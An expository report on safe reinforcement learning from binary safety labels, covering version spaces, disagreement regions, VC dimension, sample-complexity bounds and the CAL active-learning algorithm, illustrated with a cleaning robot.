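# Learning which actions are safe from few labels: version spaces, disagreement regions and finite VC dimension

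## What do labelled examples tell a learner about which actions are safe?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that must avoid harm while they learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. This is a poor way to learn which actions do damage, so the agent needs another source of information. Often the only source is a person who can look at a situation and judge whether an action is safe. Each judgement takes that person's time, so the agent should ask for as few as it can. This work therefore also draws on active learning, the field that studies programs that choose which examples someone should label.

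*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot has to vacuum a house efficiently without rolling off the stairs, driving over electrical cords or sucking up its owner's belongings. It is hard to write a formula in advance that picks out these mistakes from the robot's sensor readings, but the owner can recognise them. The owner is therefore shown an observation and a proposed movement, and labels the movement "safe" or "unsafe". This happens between cleaning runs, so the owner need not supervise the robot while it works. The paper also requires that the robot take no unsafe actions, even during training.

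A state is what the robot observes at a given moment, such as a camera image, and an action is a movement it can make in that state. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. A safety function labels each pair of state and action as safe (+1) or unsafe (−1). The true safety function, written f*, is unknown to the robot. The owner serves as the labelling oracle, which returns f*(s, a) for a state s and an action a. The robot can request labels only for states it has already observed, because it cannot produce an image of a room it has never entered.

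A learner gets less information from a yes-or-no safety label than from a numeric measurement of how safe an action is. Much of the earlier work on safe reinforcement learning assumes numeric feedback, and Bennett and colleagues show what the learner loses without it. In their example, states lie on a line and the safety value varies linearly along it. From noisy numeric measurements, a learner can fit a linear function and extrapolate, which leaves doubt only near the point where the value crosses zero. From binary labels, even noiseless ones, it can conclude nothing about the states between those labelled safe and those labelled unsafe. The case for binary labels is that people find them more natural to give.

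### Candidates and disagreement

Without assumptions about the true safety function, a label shows only whether the labelled pair of state and action is safe, and nothing about any other pair. If the true function could be any function, then for every unlabelled pair there is one function that fits all the labels so far and classifies the pair as safe, and another that also fits them and classifies it as unsafe.

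A learner can generalize beyond its labels only by assuming something about f*. It assumes that f* belongs to a candidate class F, the set of safety functions it considers possible (called a hypothesis class in learning theory). For the robot, F might contain every rule of the form "moving forward is safe until the stairs are closer than such-and-such a distance". A large and flexible F is more likely to contain f*, but each label then provides less information about neighbouring states. A number called the VC dimension measures this flexibility. The problem is realizable when F contains f* and all the labels are correct. The method's guarantees assume realizability, so they may not hold if an owner mislabels a photograph.

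Let D be the set of labels collected so far, each a triple (s, a, c) of state, action and label. The version space is the set of candidates that agree with all of them:

V(D) = {f in F : f(s, a) = c for every (s, a, c) in D}.

Before the first label, the version space is all of F. Each label removes the candidates that contradict it. The disagreement region is the set of state-action pairs to which at least two surviving candidates give different labels. Bennett and colleagues keep a separate region of states for each action. This makes sense for a robot at the top of the stairs, where the surviving candidates may all label staying still as safe but give different labels to turning.

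Every pair of state and action now falls into one of three groups.

| Group | Labels from the surviving candidates | May the agent take the action? | Is a label worth requesting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified safe | all safe | yes | no |
| Certified unsafe | all unsafe | no | no |
| Disagreement region | some safe, some unsafe | not until a label settles the matter | yes |

A cautious agent avoids both actions that are certified unsafe and actions that are merely in doubt. The difference matters when it chooses which actions to ask its owner about, because asking about an action that every candidate already labels unsafe would waste the owner's time.

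Two facts make this division useful, and each has a one-line proof.

- In the realizable case, certified verdicts are always right. The true function f* agrees with every label, so it belongs to V(D), and a label on which all of V(D) agrees is therefore the label that f* gives.
- The disagreement region never grows. New labels only remove candidates from V(D), so any two candidates that disagree about a pair afterwards were both there, and disagreed about it, before.

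The first proof uses no probabilities. The correctness of certified verdicts depends only on the assumption about F, not on how many labels the learner has or whether it chose them or received them at random. Verdicts that follow from three labels are as reliable as those that follow from three thousand, but they cover less of the space. Learning theory normally guarantees only that a learner will, with high probability, rarely be wrong.

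A label removes candidates only if the labelled pair is in the disagreement region. All the candidates already agree on a certified pair, so labelling it removes none of them. Labelling a pair in the disagreement region removes at least one candidate, whether the label is safe or unsafe, and takes that pair out of the region.

### A threshold on a line

The simplest case that shows all of this has a single action, "move forward", and states that are numbers between 0 and 1. Each state is the robot's position along a corridor, with the far wall at 0 and the top step at 1. For each threshold t, the candidate function f_t labels the action safe in states up to and including t and unsafe beyond it. The true threshold is unknown.

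Suppose the owner labels the action safe at 0.3 and unsafe at 0.8. The first label removes every threshold below 0.3 and the second removes every threshold of 0.8 or more, so the version space consists of the thresholds from 0.3 up to, but not including, 0.8. All of these thresholds permit the action at states up to 0.3, so those states are certified safe. They all forbid it at states from 0.8 upwards, so those are certified unsafe. Only the states strictly between 0.3 and 0.8 remain in doubt. At 0.5, for instance, a threshold of 0.6 permits the action and a threshold of 0.4 forbids it, and both fit the labels.

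So two labels have settled half the corridor, which contains infinitely many states. A third label at 0.2 would add nothing, because that state is already settled. A label at 0.55 would halve the uncertain stretch, whatever the answer. At 0.75, a "safe" label would leave only the stretch from 0.75 to 0.8 uncertain, while an "unsafe" label would shorten the uncertain stretch by only 0.05. The label of any point in the disagreement region is therefore informative, but how informative it is varies.

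Labels chosen at random are mostly redundant here. If the owner labelled a hundred positions at random, the version space would depend on at most two of them, the highest position labelled safe and the lowest labelled unsafe. In *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015) study the general case. They define the version space compression set as the smallest subset of the labels that yields the same version space, and show that its size determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many labels a disagreement-based learner requests.

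In two dimensions the regions have less regular shapes. Suppose the robot may drive anywhere inside some unknown rectangle with sides parallel to the walls, and the owner has labelled the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) safe and the point (3, 3) unsafe, in metres. Every rectangle that contains the two safe points contains the whole square between them, so the square is certified safe. Any rectangle that contains this square and a point with both coordinates above 3 also contains (3, 3), which is unsafe, so every such point is certified unsafe. The point (4, 1.5) is further from the square than (3, 3) is, but it is still in doubt because a long, low rectangle can contain it and both safe points without containing (3, 3). The points that a label certifies depend on the shape of the candidate regions, and distance from the labelled point can be a poor guide to which points those are.

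### From version spaces to questions

Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) describes a procedure that finds all the rules consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. It needs no backtracking because each new example only eliminates the rules that conflict with it. The paper discusses the procedure's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy.

A version space can be infinite, as it is for thresholds, so a program cannot always list its members. Mitchell's solution was to track its boundaries. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) summarises the method. The learner stores the most specific consistent concepts, which classify as little as possible as positive, and the most general ones, which classify as much as possible as positive. If "positive" means "safe", the most specific candidate is the most cautious.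 In the corridor, this is the threshold at 0.3, the most permissive candidates are just below 0.8, and the disagreement region lies between them.

In the corridor and rectangle examples, one candidate labels as safe exactly the states that are certified safe. When the candidates are straight-line boundaries in a plane, however, the certified safe area is an intersection of many half-planes, which no single straight line can describe. The learner's cautious rule then lies outside F, and the learner has to consult the whole version space to apply it.

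A learner can eliminate candidates whether or not it chooses its own examples. A passive learner receives labels on points drawn at random, while an active learner has some control over which points are labelled. Cohn and colleagues have the active learner ask only about points inside the disagreement region, which they call the region of uncertainty. It draws unlabelled points freely, discards those on which the surviving candidates agree, and sends the rest to the oracle. This rule had already appeared in an earlier conference paper, *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*. The rule suits problems where examples are easy to collect but hard to label, and Cohn and colleagues mention speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful but labelling speech segments is laborious. Wiener and colleagues trace the whole disagreement-based approach to active learning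 back to Cohn and colleagues' work.

The rule is based on the probability that a randomly drawn point falls in the disagreement region. This probability is an upper limit on the error of any surviving candidate, since a surviving candidate can differ from f* only inside the region. It is also the chance that the next random label will give the learner new information. So as a passive learner's disagreement region shrinks, a growing share of the labels it receives is useless.

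In one test, Cohn and colleagues used selective sampling to learn when an electrical power system is secure. The system is secure while its load parameters stay within a certain range, and outside that range it risks thermal overload and brownout. The oracle was a time-consuming system of equations that determines whether a given set of loads is secure. Cohn and colleagues trained neural networks on 500 random examples, then added 2,000 more from a single round of selective sampling. These networks misclassified 4.21% of about 15,000 test points, compared with 4.82% for networks trained on 2,500 random examples. The gain is modest, and the networks could only approximate the true disagreement region. The scoring is a more serious limitation for safety, because the error rate combines secure loads classified as insecure with insecure loads classified as secure, and the difference would matter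 a great deal to an operator.

### Abstaining where the candidates differ

A learner that is unsure about a point can ask for its label. If it must respond at once and has nobody to ask, it can abstain instead. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) develops the theory of abstaining. A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a selection function that determines, for each point, whether the classifier answers or abstains. Its coverage is the probability that it answers on a random point, and its risk is its error rate on the points it answers. Risk usually rises with coverage, and the paper studies this trade-off.

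At one extreme, El-Yaniv and Wiener require zero risk with certainty, which they call perfect learning. Their strategy uses only the version space. It takes any surviving candidate as the classifier and abstains wherever the surviving candidates disagree. Its risk is zero because every survivor agrees with f* on the points where they are unanimous. Many practical classifiers abstain when an internal confidence score falls below a cut-off, but El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the optimal rule does not have this form.

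The rule is optimal among methods that never err. Suppose a rival method gives an answer at some point where two surviving candidates differ. Its answer contradicts one of them, and that candidate fits all the labels, so it could be the truth. In that case the rival would have received the same labels, given the same answer, and been wrong. A method that is certain to make no errors can therefore answer only where all candidates in the version space agree. For a given candidate class, the two certified groups are everything that a set of labels can establish with certainty. An algorithm can get more from the same labels only by assuming more or accepting some risk of error.

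How much is that? For a finite candidate class with |F| members and m randomly drawn labels, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 candidates, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the learner classifies nearly 93% of points and is right on all of them. Its bound contains |F| itself because the learner must never be wrong. The corresponding bound for an ordinary learner, which picks one surviving candidate and tolerates a small error, contains only the logarithm of |F|. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some classes and distributions no perfect learner can do better, apart from constant factors, so the larger term is not an artefact of their proof.

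For infinite classes, coverage can stay at zero however many labels the learner has. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct an example using straight-line classifiers in the plane, an ordinary and well-behaved class. The data lie on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true boundary passes between them. After any finite number of labels, the certified area on each side is a polygon with its corners at labelled points on the arc. The polygon touches the arc only at those corners, so the unlabelled points, which have all of the probability, lie outside it. Between any two neighbouring labelled points, a line consistent with the labels can still cut off part of the arc.

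An ordinary learner would do well on this example, because any line that fits a few thousand labels will misclassify only a tiny fraction of the arcs. But the remaining error could be anywhere, so a learner that requires certainty must allow for it everywhere. The disagreement region can therefore be large even when the candidates are very accurate. This construction is a worst case. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage for the same straight-line classifiers approaches 100% when the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. Whether unanimity is a practical standard therefore depends on the distribution of the states as well as on the candidate class.

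### The price of the two errors

A rule that can end up abstaining everywhere makes sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite medical diagnosis as a field that can require extremely low risk. Safety labels are another case where the errors differ this much. If the robot mistakes an unsafe action for a safe one, it falls down the stairs. If it holds back from a safe action, a patch of carpet stays dirty or the owner has to answer one more question.

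In the corridor example, with labels at 0.3 and 0.8, a learner that had to pick one threshold might sensibly choose the midpoint, 0.55. If the true threshold is 0.35, this learner sends the robot forward at 0.5 and causes an accident. The learner that waits for unanimity stops the robot at 0.3. It loses at most the stretch between 0.3 and the true threshold, and one more label can recover part of that.

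An agent can safely abstain only if it has something harmless to do instead. A program that reads medical scans can return no answer and pass the case to a doctor, but a robot in the middle of a room is always doing something, even if it is standing still. Bennett and colleagues therefore assume, in addition to realizability, that the agent knows from the start one policy that is always safe. For the cleaning robot, "don't move" is such a policy. In other applications, the fallback might be to end the run early or hand control to an expert. This assumption limits where the method can be used, since a car in fast traffic does not become safe by stopping, and designers would have to find a safe fallback before they could apply the method.

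Given a fallback, Bennett and colleagues can bound how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. Suppose an episode, one run of the agent through its environment, lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let U(D) be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of reaching a state during an episode where the safety of some action is still in doubt. Then the best policy that the agent can certify as safe earns, on average, at most H × U(D) less than the best truly safe policy. Intuitively, the agent could imitate the better policy until the first doubtful state and then use the fallback. It would lose reward only in episodes that contain such a state, and at most H in each. With 200 steps and U(D) at 1%, the average loss is at most 2 units out of a possible 200.

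This limit depends on how likely a safe policy is to encounter the disagreement region, not on the region's size. If the robot can reach the cellar only by the stairs, which a safe policy avoids, it can remain uncertain about every object in the cellar forever and still clean just as well upstairs.

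## Why does the class of candidate functions need finite VC dimension?

If f* could be any function, labels reveal nothing about unlabelled states. Suppose the robot's corridor has 1,000 distinguishable positions and F contains all 2^1000 ways of labelling them. After the owner has labelled 900 positions, 2^100 candidates remain, and at each unlabelled position exactly half of them permit the robot to move forward, the same fraction as before any labelling. If F contains only thresholds, it has only 1,001 candidates for the same positions, and two labels on neighbouring positions can determine the labels of all the others.

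Learning fails in the same way for a smaller F if F can still label some large set of states in every possible way, because a learner whose states all come from that set is no better off than the one above. The VC dimension measures how large such a set can be.

### Shattering

A candidate class shatters a set of k points if, for each of the 2^k ways to label those points safe or unsafe, some candidate in the class labels them that way. For a single action, the points are states. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets. VC stands for Vapnik and Chervonenkis. According to *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023), they arrived at the measure by generalizing the shattering properties of half-spaces to arbitrary classes.

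To show that a class has VC dimension d, we find one set of d points that it shatters and prove that it shatters no set of d + 1 points. The table gives both steps for four classes. The arguments for intervals and rectangles come from *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989), which made VC dimension central to the theory of learning from examples.

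| Candidates | VC dimension | A set they shatter | Why they shatter no larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | one point | if the farther of two points is safe, the nearer one must be too |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | two points | if the outer two of three points are safe, the middle one must be too |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the walls | 4 | the midpoints of a square's four sides | four of any five points fix the smallest rectangle around them all, which then contains the fifth |
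| Half-spaces in n dimensions | n + 1 | the origin and the n points one unit along each axis | any n + 2 points include two groups that no flat boundary can separate |

Half-spaces in n dimensions, in the last row, have VC dimension n + 1. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and in the plane it is a half-plane. The candidate labels a point x safe when w·x + b is positive, where w is a list of n numbers and b is a single number. To give the origin the label y₀ and the n unit points (one coordinate 1, the rest 0) the labels y₁ to yₙ, each +1 or −1, we can set b = y₀ and wᵢ = yᵢ − y₀. The expression then equals y₀ at the origin and yᵢ at the i-th unit point, so every labelling of these n + 1 points is possible. No set of n + 2 points can be labelled in every way, because Radon's theorem states that any such set splits into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex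 shapes containing them) share a point. If one group were safe and the other unsafe, the shared point would have to lie on both sides of the boundary. For example, no straight line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other.

In all four classes the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters in the rule, but this does not hold in general. The class of rules "safe when sin(ax) is positive" has one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension. A finite class F can have any number of parameters, but its VC dimension is at most log₂|F|, because shattering d points takes 2^d different candidates. A class of 100 candidates therefore has VC dimension at most 6.

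Natural classes can have infinite VC dimension. If electrical cords cross the corridor, the safe positions form several separate intervals. Blumer and colleagues show that unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s. If the designer cannot limit the number of cords, s is unbounded and the VC dimension d is infinite.

### What goes wrong when the dimension is infinite

Blumer and colleagues prove that a class is learnable, in the sense that some fixed number of random labels is enough for every distribution of points and every f* in the class, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. (Their theorem excludes trivial classes and requires a mild technical condition that practically all classes of interest meet.)

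The proof that finiteness is necessary adds probabilities to the opening example. Suppose F shatters a set of k points, and states are drawn uniformly from this set. A learner with m labels has seen at most m of the points. At an unseen point, any answer it gives is wrong for exactly half of the candidates that fit its labels. Its error averaged over all labellings is therefore at least (k − m)/2k, so for some labelling the error is at least this large. With 1,000 labels and a shattered set of 100,000 points, this bound is 49.5%, hardly better than tossing a coin. If d is infinite, then for any number of labels, F shatters a set large enough to keep the error this high.

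*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) shows that even a learner that chooses which points to have labelled needs at least on the order of d labels in the worst case, where d is the VC dimension.

The theorem still allows classes like the corridor with cords to be learned. No single number of labels works for every f* in such a class, but the number may depend on how complicated f* is. Blumer and colleagues describe an efficient method for learning unions of intervals, in which the number of labels needed grows with the number of intervals in the true function. A designer who uses this method without knowing the number of cords cannot say beforehand how many labels will be enough, which is a drawback when the labels are about safety.

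### Counting the labellings

Finite VC dimension helps because it sharply limits how many different labellings F can produce on a given set of points. The result is known as Sauer's lemma, although several people discovered it independently. If F has VC dimension d, then on any m points its candidates produce at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

different labellings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m ≥ d ≥ 1 this sum is at most (em/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718.

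The proof is by induction on the number of points. If we remove one point, x, the other m − 1 points have at most C(m − 1, 0) + … + C(m − 1, d) labellings, by induction. Putting x back adds one labelling for each "double" labelling, meaning a labelling of the other points that allows both labels of x. If the double labellings shattered a set A, then F would shatter A together with x, so A can have at most d − 1 points. By induction again, there are at most C(m − 1, 0) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1) double labellings. By Pascal's rule, the two bounds add up to C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d), which is the bound for m points.

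For d = 10 and 1,000 points, the sum is about 3 × 10^23, and the simpler formula gives about 2 × 10^24. Without the restriction, there would be 2^1000 labellings, or about 10^301. Either F can label some set of every size in all possible ways, or the number of labellings grows no faster than a fixed power of m.

### From counting to a guarantee

We want to know how many random labels a passive learner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate consistent with the labels has error at most ε. A candidate's error is the probability that it differs from f* on a random point.

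For a finite class the argument takes a few lines. Consider one candidate whose error exceeds ε. Each random label contradicts it with probability greater than ε, so it survives m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |F| such candidates. By the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities), the chance that any of them survives is at most |F| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ once

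m ≥ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 100 candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 760 labels are enough.

This bound is useless for an infinite class, because |F| is infinite. But many candidates differ only at points that are never drawn, so the proof in Blumer and colleagues, which builds on Vapnik and Chervonenkis, can replace |F| with a count of labellings. The proof adds an imaginary second batch of m random points, which the learner never sees. If m is at least 2/ε, a candidate with error above ε that survives the first batch, meaning it makes no mistakes there, will make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second with probability at least one half. So the probability that some candidate with error above ε survives is at most twice the probability that some candidate makes no mistakes on the first batch and at least εm/2 on the second.

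Only 2m points now matter, and Sauer's lemma limits the candidates to (2em/d)^d different patterns of mistakes on them. Fix one pattern and shuffle the 2m points at random between the batches, which changes nothing, since all of them come from the same distribution. The probability that every one of the mistakes lands in the second batch is at most 2^(−εm/2), much as if each mistake had to win a coin toss. The union bound over the patterns then puts the chance that a bad candidate survives at no more than

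2 · (2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

The middle factor grows like a power of m and the last one shrinks exponentially, so the product soon becomes tiny. Blumer and colleagues work out that it falls to δ or below when m is at least the larger of

(4/ε) · log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε).

The number of labels needed is on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first expression is about 2,130 and the second is 82,754, so about 83,000 labels are enough. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the first expression only to about 8,400 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second does not contain δ, so 83,000 labels are still enough. Halving ε, however, more than doubles the number of labels required.

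### How literally to take 83,000

The formula's figure of 83,000 is a poor guide to how many labels to plan for, because much of it comes from simplifying the algebra. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) quotes the bound in its unsimplified form, and solving that numerically for the same values gives about 29,000.

The bound also has to cover the worst distribution of states and the worst class with the given VC dimension. A particular class can need far fewer labels, as rectangles show. Their VC dimension is d = 4, for which the general formula requires about 33,000 labels. Blumer and colleagues analyse a learner that picks the smallest rectangle around the points labelled safe. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so it can be wrong only in the strips between their sides. If the learner has seen a point in each of four strips of probability ε/4 along the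 inner sides of the true rectangle, its error is below ε. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ after (4/ε) · ln(4/δ) labels. With the same ε and δ as before, that is about 1,750 labels, a nineteenth of the general figure. The smaller figure applies only to the smallest rectangle, not to every candidate that fits the labels.

The same paper shows that, in the worst case, any learner needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ) labels, here about 300. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) improved the part of this lower bound that depends on d, and showed that the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The upper bound differs only in that it multiplies d by log(1/ε).

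Hanneke removed that factor in 2015 with a learner that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. His result describes how the number of labels required grows, but it doesn't give a useful estimate at this scale. The proof has a constant of 1,800, which gives about 2.9 million labels for the example above, and he notes that the constants are large.

The improved guarantee covers the majority vote, which need not belong to F, whereas this report's method for certifying actions as safe depends on what all the surviving candidates have in common. Hanneke (2015) points out in a companion paper, *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, that for some classes the logarithmic factor is unavoidable for learners that simply pick a surviving candidate. A guarantee for every survivor in every class must therefore include this factor.

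### Nearly right one by one, in dispute together

A surviving candidate's error region is the set of points where it differs from f*. The disagreement region is the union of these error regions, because wherever a survivor is wrong it disagrees with f*, which is also a survivor, and wherever two survivors disagree one of them is wrong. Finite VC dimension guarantees that each error region has probability at most ε once there are enough labels, but it does not guarantee that the regions overlap. So a hundred of them can have a combined probability of 100ε, and infinitely many can cover the whole input space.

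This is why El-Yaniv and Wiener's coverage bound is so much weaker than the bound for a single survivor. In the earlier example with 100 candidates and 1,000 labels, their bound allows the survivors to disagree on up to 7.2% of points, while each survivor is wrong on at most 0.76%. The gap is far wider in their example with two arcs, where the survivors disagree on every unlabelled point. Yet the candidates there are half-planes, which have VC dimension 3, so about 25,000 labels guarantee with 95% probability that every surviving half-plane is at least 99% accurate.

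In some classes, most of the points in doubt are unsafe, so the doubt matters less to a cautious agent. A class is intersection-closed if the overlap of any two candidates' safe areas is also the safe area of some candidate. Thresholds and rectangles have this property, but half-planes do not. For intersection-closed classes, Hanneke proves that the rule "permit only what every survivor permits" has an error on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/m after m random labels, without the logarithmic factor. This rule's only mistakes are forbidding safe points. So, for states drawn from the same distribution, nearly all the safe ones are certified, and any large disagreement region that remains consists mostly of unsafe points. The agent loses little by avoiding them, but a learner that asks about every doubtful point will still take up its owner's time with them.

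Bounding the whole disagreement region requires a quantity other than d. For a particular distribution and true function, that quantity is the disagreement coefficient, which measures how fast the region shrinks as the permitted error shrinks. Its worst-case value is the star number, the size of the largest set of points where, for each point, some other candidate disagrees with a given candidate at that point and agrees with it on the rest of the set. Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is at least d but can be infinite even when d is 2.

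## How does asking only where candidates disagree reduce the number of labels?

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed asking for labels only inside the disagreement region, which avoids the redundant labels that a passive learner uses. The algorithm built on this rule is called CAL, after their initials. Hanneke (2011) points out in *Activized Learning* that they did not work out in general how many labels the rule needs. Researchers later found that the number depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks.

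### The algorithm

Take a single action, so that a safety function labels states. CAL starts with the whole candidate class F as its version space V and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a state x from the distribution, without its label.
2. Look for a candidate in V that labels x safe and another that labels x unsafe.
3. If both exist, x is in the disagreement region. Ask the oracle for f*(x) and remove from V every candidate that gives the other label.
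4. If all of V gives x the same label, record that label as inferred and leave V unchanged.

The loop ends when the label budget runs out or the disagreement region is empty. CAL then returns any candidate left in V. An agent that acts only on certified verdicts would keep all of V instead.

Skipping labels in step 4 loses no information in the realizable case. When all the candidates in V agree on the label of x, they are right, so requesting the label would remove none of them. So if V equals the version space of a learner that has requested every label so far, the two are still equal after x. By induction, they are equal after every draw. Wiener and colleagues build their analysis of CAL on this fact.

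So if CAL and a passive learner receive the same stream of states, they certify the same states at every moment and differ only in how many labels the owner has to provide. CAL therefore has every guarantee after m draws that a passive learner has after m labels.

### Ten thousand states in a corridor

In the corridor, the candidates are thresholds. If the robot draws 10,000 positions uniformly at random, how many labels will CAL request?

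When the n-th position arrives, the disagreement region is the gap between the highest earlier position labelled safe and the lowest earlier position labelled unsafe. The new position falls in that gap only if it is the highest safe or lowest unsafe position among all n drawn so far. At most two of the n positions meet that condition. All n are drawn independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have arrived last. The chance that CAL requests a label for the n-th position is therefore at most 2/n.

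CAL always asks about the first position, so the expected number of questions is at most

1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/10,000 ≈ 18.6.

That is about 19 labels, where a passive learner would use 10,000 and finish with the same version space. About half of the 19 come from the first 100 draws, and fewer than five come from the last 9,000. By the same formula, a 10,001st position would fall inside the remaining gap with probability at most 2/10,001, so on average the robot is still unsure about no more than 0.02% of positions. A passive learner that stopped after 19 labels would on average be unsure about as much as 10%.

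This calculation holds for any distribution, uniform or not, that never produces the same position twice, as long as the draws are independent.

Binary search needs slightly fewer labels than CAL, but it must have the whole pool of 10,000 positions in advance. It sorts them and always queries the middle of the positions still in doubt. The threshold can fall in 10,001 places relative to the pool, and 14 labels are enough because they can distinguish up to 2^14 = 16,384 places. CAL queries whichever doubtful position arrives next, which may lie close to one end of the gap and rule out few places for the threshold. The difference is still modest, since a pool ten times larger requires about 4.6 more labels with CAL and about 3.3 more with binary search.

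Binary search depends on thresholds being ordered, and it has no obvious counterpart for rectangles or half-planes. CAL works with any candidate class. Hanneke reports that researchers call this approach "mellow" because it never requests labels it can infer but doesn't otherwise search for informative points. Other methods do search for them. Query by Committee, for example, takes account of how much the candidates disagree about a point, while CAL only checks whether they disagree.

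Thresholds are the standard example of the benefits of active learning. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses them to show an exponential saving in labels. Passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach error ε, while binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε). He adds that savings this large typically appear only for relatively simple classes, such as linear classifiers, and under favourable noise conditions.

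### Narrowing once and narrowing repeatedly

The logarithm comes from shrinking the disagreement region again after each label. Hanneke also analyses a simpler variant of CAL that computes the region only once. It uses half its label budget on random states, computes the disagreement region, and then requests labels only for states inside it.

In the corridor, 141 random labels leave a gap that covers at most 2/142 of positions on average, or 1.4%. About 139 of the remaining 9,859 positions fall in the gap, and labelling those too brings the total to 280. No other size for the random batch does noticeably better. Narrowing once therefore reduces the number of labels from 10,000 to a small multiple of its square root, while CAL, which narrows after every question, needs 19. The power-system test by Cohn and colleagues was closer to narrowing once, because it used a single round of selective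 sampling after an initial random batch.

### The disagreement coefficient

The corridor is an easy case because thresholds with small errors all disagree with f* close to the same point. In the earlier example of half-planes and two arcs, the survivors are all nearly correct but still disagree about every unlabelled state. To predict how CAL will do on a problem, we need to know how much larger the disagreement region can be than the errors of the candidates that produce it.

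The disagreement coefficient measures this. Let P be the probability of a set of states under the distribution they come from. Let B(f*, r) be the set of candidates that differ from f* on at most a fraction r of states, and let DIS(B(f*, r)) be the disagreement region of that set. Then

θ(r0) = sup over r > r0 of P(DIS(B(f*, r))) / r,

where "sup" means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. If every surviving candidate has error at most r, for some r above r0, the survivors disagree on at most a fraction θ(r0) · r of states. The cut-off r0 excludes errors too small to matter for the task. With r0 = 0 the definition covers every error level, and the value is simply called θ.

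A probability is at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1/r and θ(r0) is at most 1/r0. A bound on θ(r0) is useful only if it is well below 1/r0.

If positions are uniform on the corridor, a threshold differs from the true threshold t on at most a fraction r of positions exactly when it lies within r of t. These thresholds disagree only between t − r and t + r, which has probability 2r, or less if it runs into the end of the corridor, so θ = 2.

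**Intervals.** Suppose the safe positions form one stretch from a to b. Each end can move in two directions, so θ is at least 4. Once the permitted error r exceeds the width b − a, a candidate can also drop the true stretch and mark a tiny stretch anywhere else as safe, so the disagreement region is the whole corridor. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, gives θ as the larger of 4 and 1/(b − a). For example, θ is 4 if half the corridor is safe and 10 if a tenth is. The coefficient therefore depends on the true function as well as on the class, and it grows without limit as the safe stretch narrows.

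**Half-spaces through the origin.** Suppose the states are uniform on the surface of a sphere in n dimensions, and each candidate's boundary passes through the centre. Each candidate is then fixed by the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Two candidates whose directions differ by an angle α disagree on a fraction α/π of the sphere, so B(f*, r) contains the candidates whose directions are within an angle πr of the true one. These candidates disagree only about states within an angle πr of the true boundary, which form a thin band around an equator. For small r and large n, the band's probability is about r√(2πn), so the ratio is about 2.5√n. Hanneke quotes proven lower and upper bounds of (π/4)√n and π√n for every n above 2.

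The square root arises because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so even a thin band around the equator covers much of the surface. θ is at most 10 in 10 dimensions and at most 100 in 1,000 dimensions.

A robot's states will not be uniformly distributed, but θ is not very sensitive to that. Hanneke notes that if two distributions never differ by more than a factor of 2 in the probability they give to any set of states, their values of θ differ by at most a factor of 4. Hanneke also notes that if the robot divides its time between two rooms, θ for the mixture is at most the sum of the values for each room. For linear boundaries in general, Wiener and colleagues report that θ stays finite when the states have a bounded density on a bounded area and the true boundary crosses that area at a point where the density is continuous. θ can still depend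 heavily on where the true boundary lies.

### The halving argument

If θ is finite, a three-step argument bounds the number of labels CAL requests. The argument repeatedly applies the passive guarantee from the previous section inside the disagreement region.

Suppose the region currently has probability p and r0 = 0. The draws that land in this region are independent draws from the original distribution restricted to the region, so the passive guarantee applies to them.

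First, let k such draws arrive. By Blumer and colleagues' bound, with the permitted error set to 1/(2θ), every candidate that fits all k labels is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(2θ) of the region, with probability at least 1 − δ', once k is at least the larger of

8θ · log₂(2/δ') and 16θd · log₂(26θ).

This is on the order of θ(d log θ + log(1/δ')) labels.

Second, we convert this into an error over all states. Every survivor agrees with f* outside the region, so its overall error is at most p · 1/(2θ) = p/(2θ).

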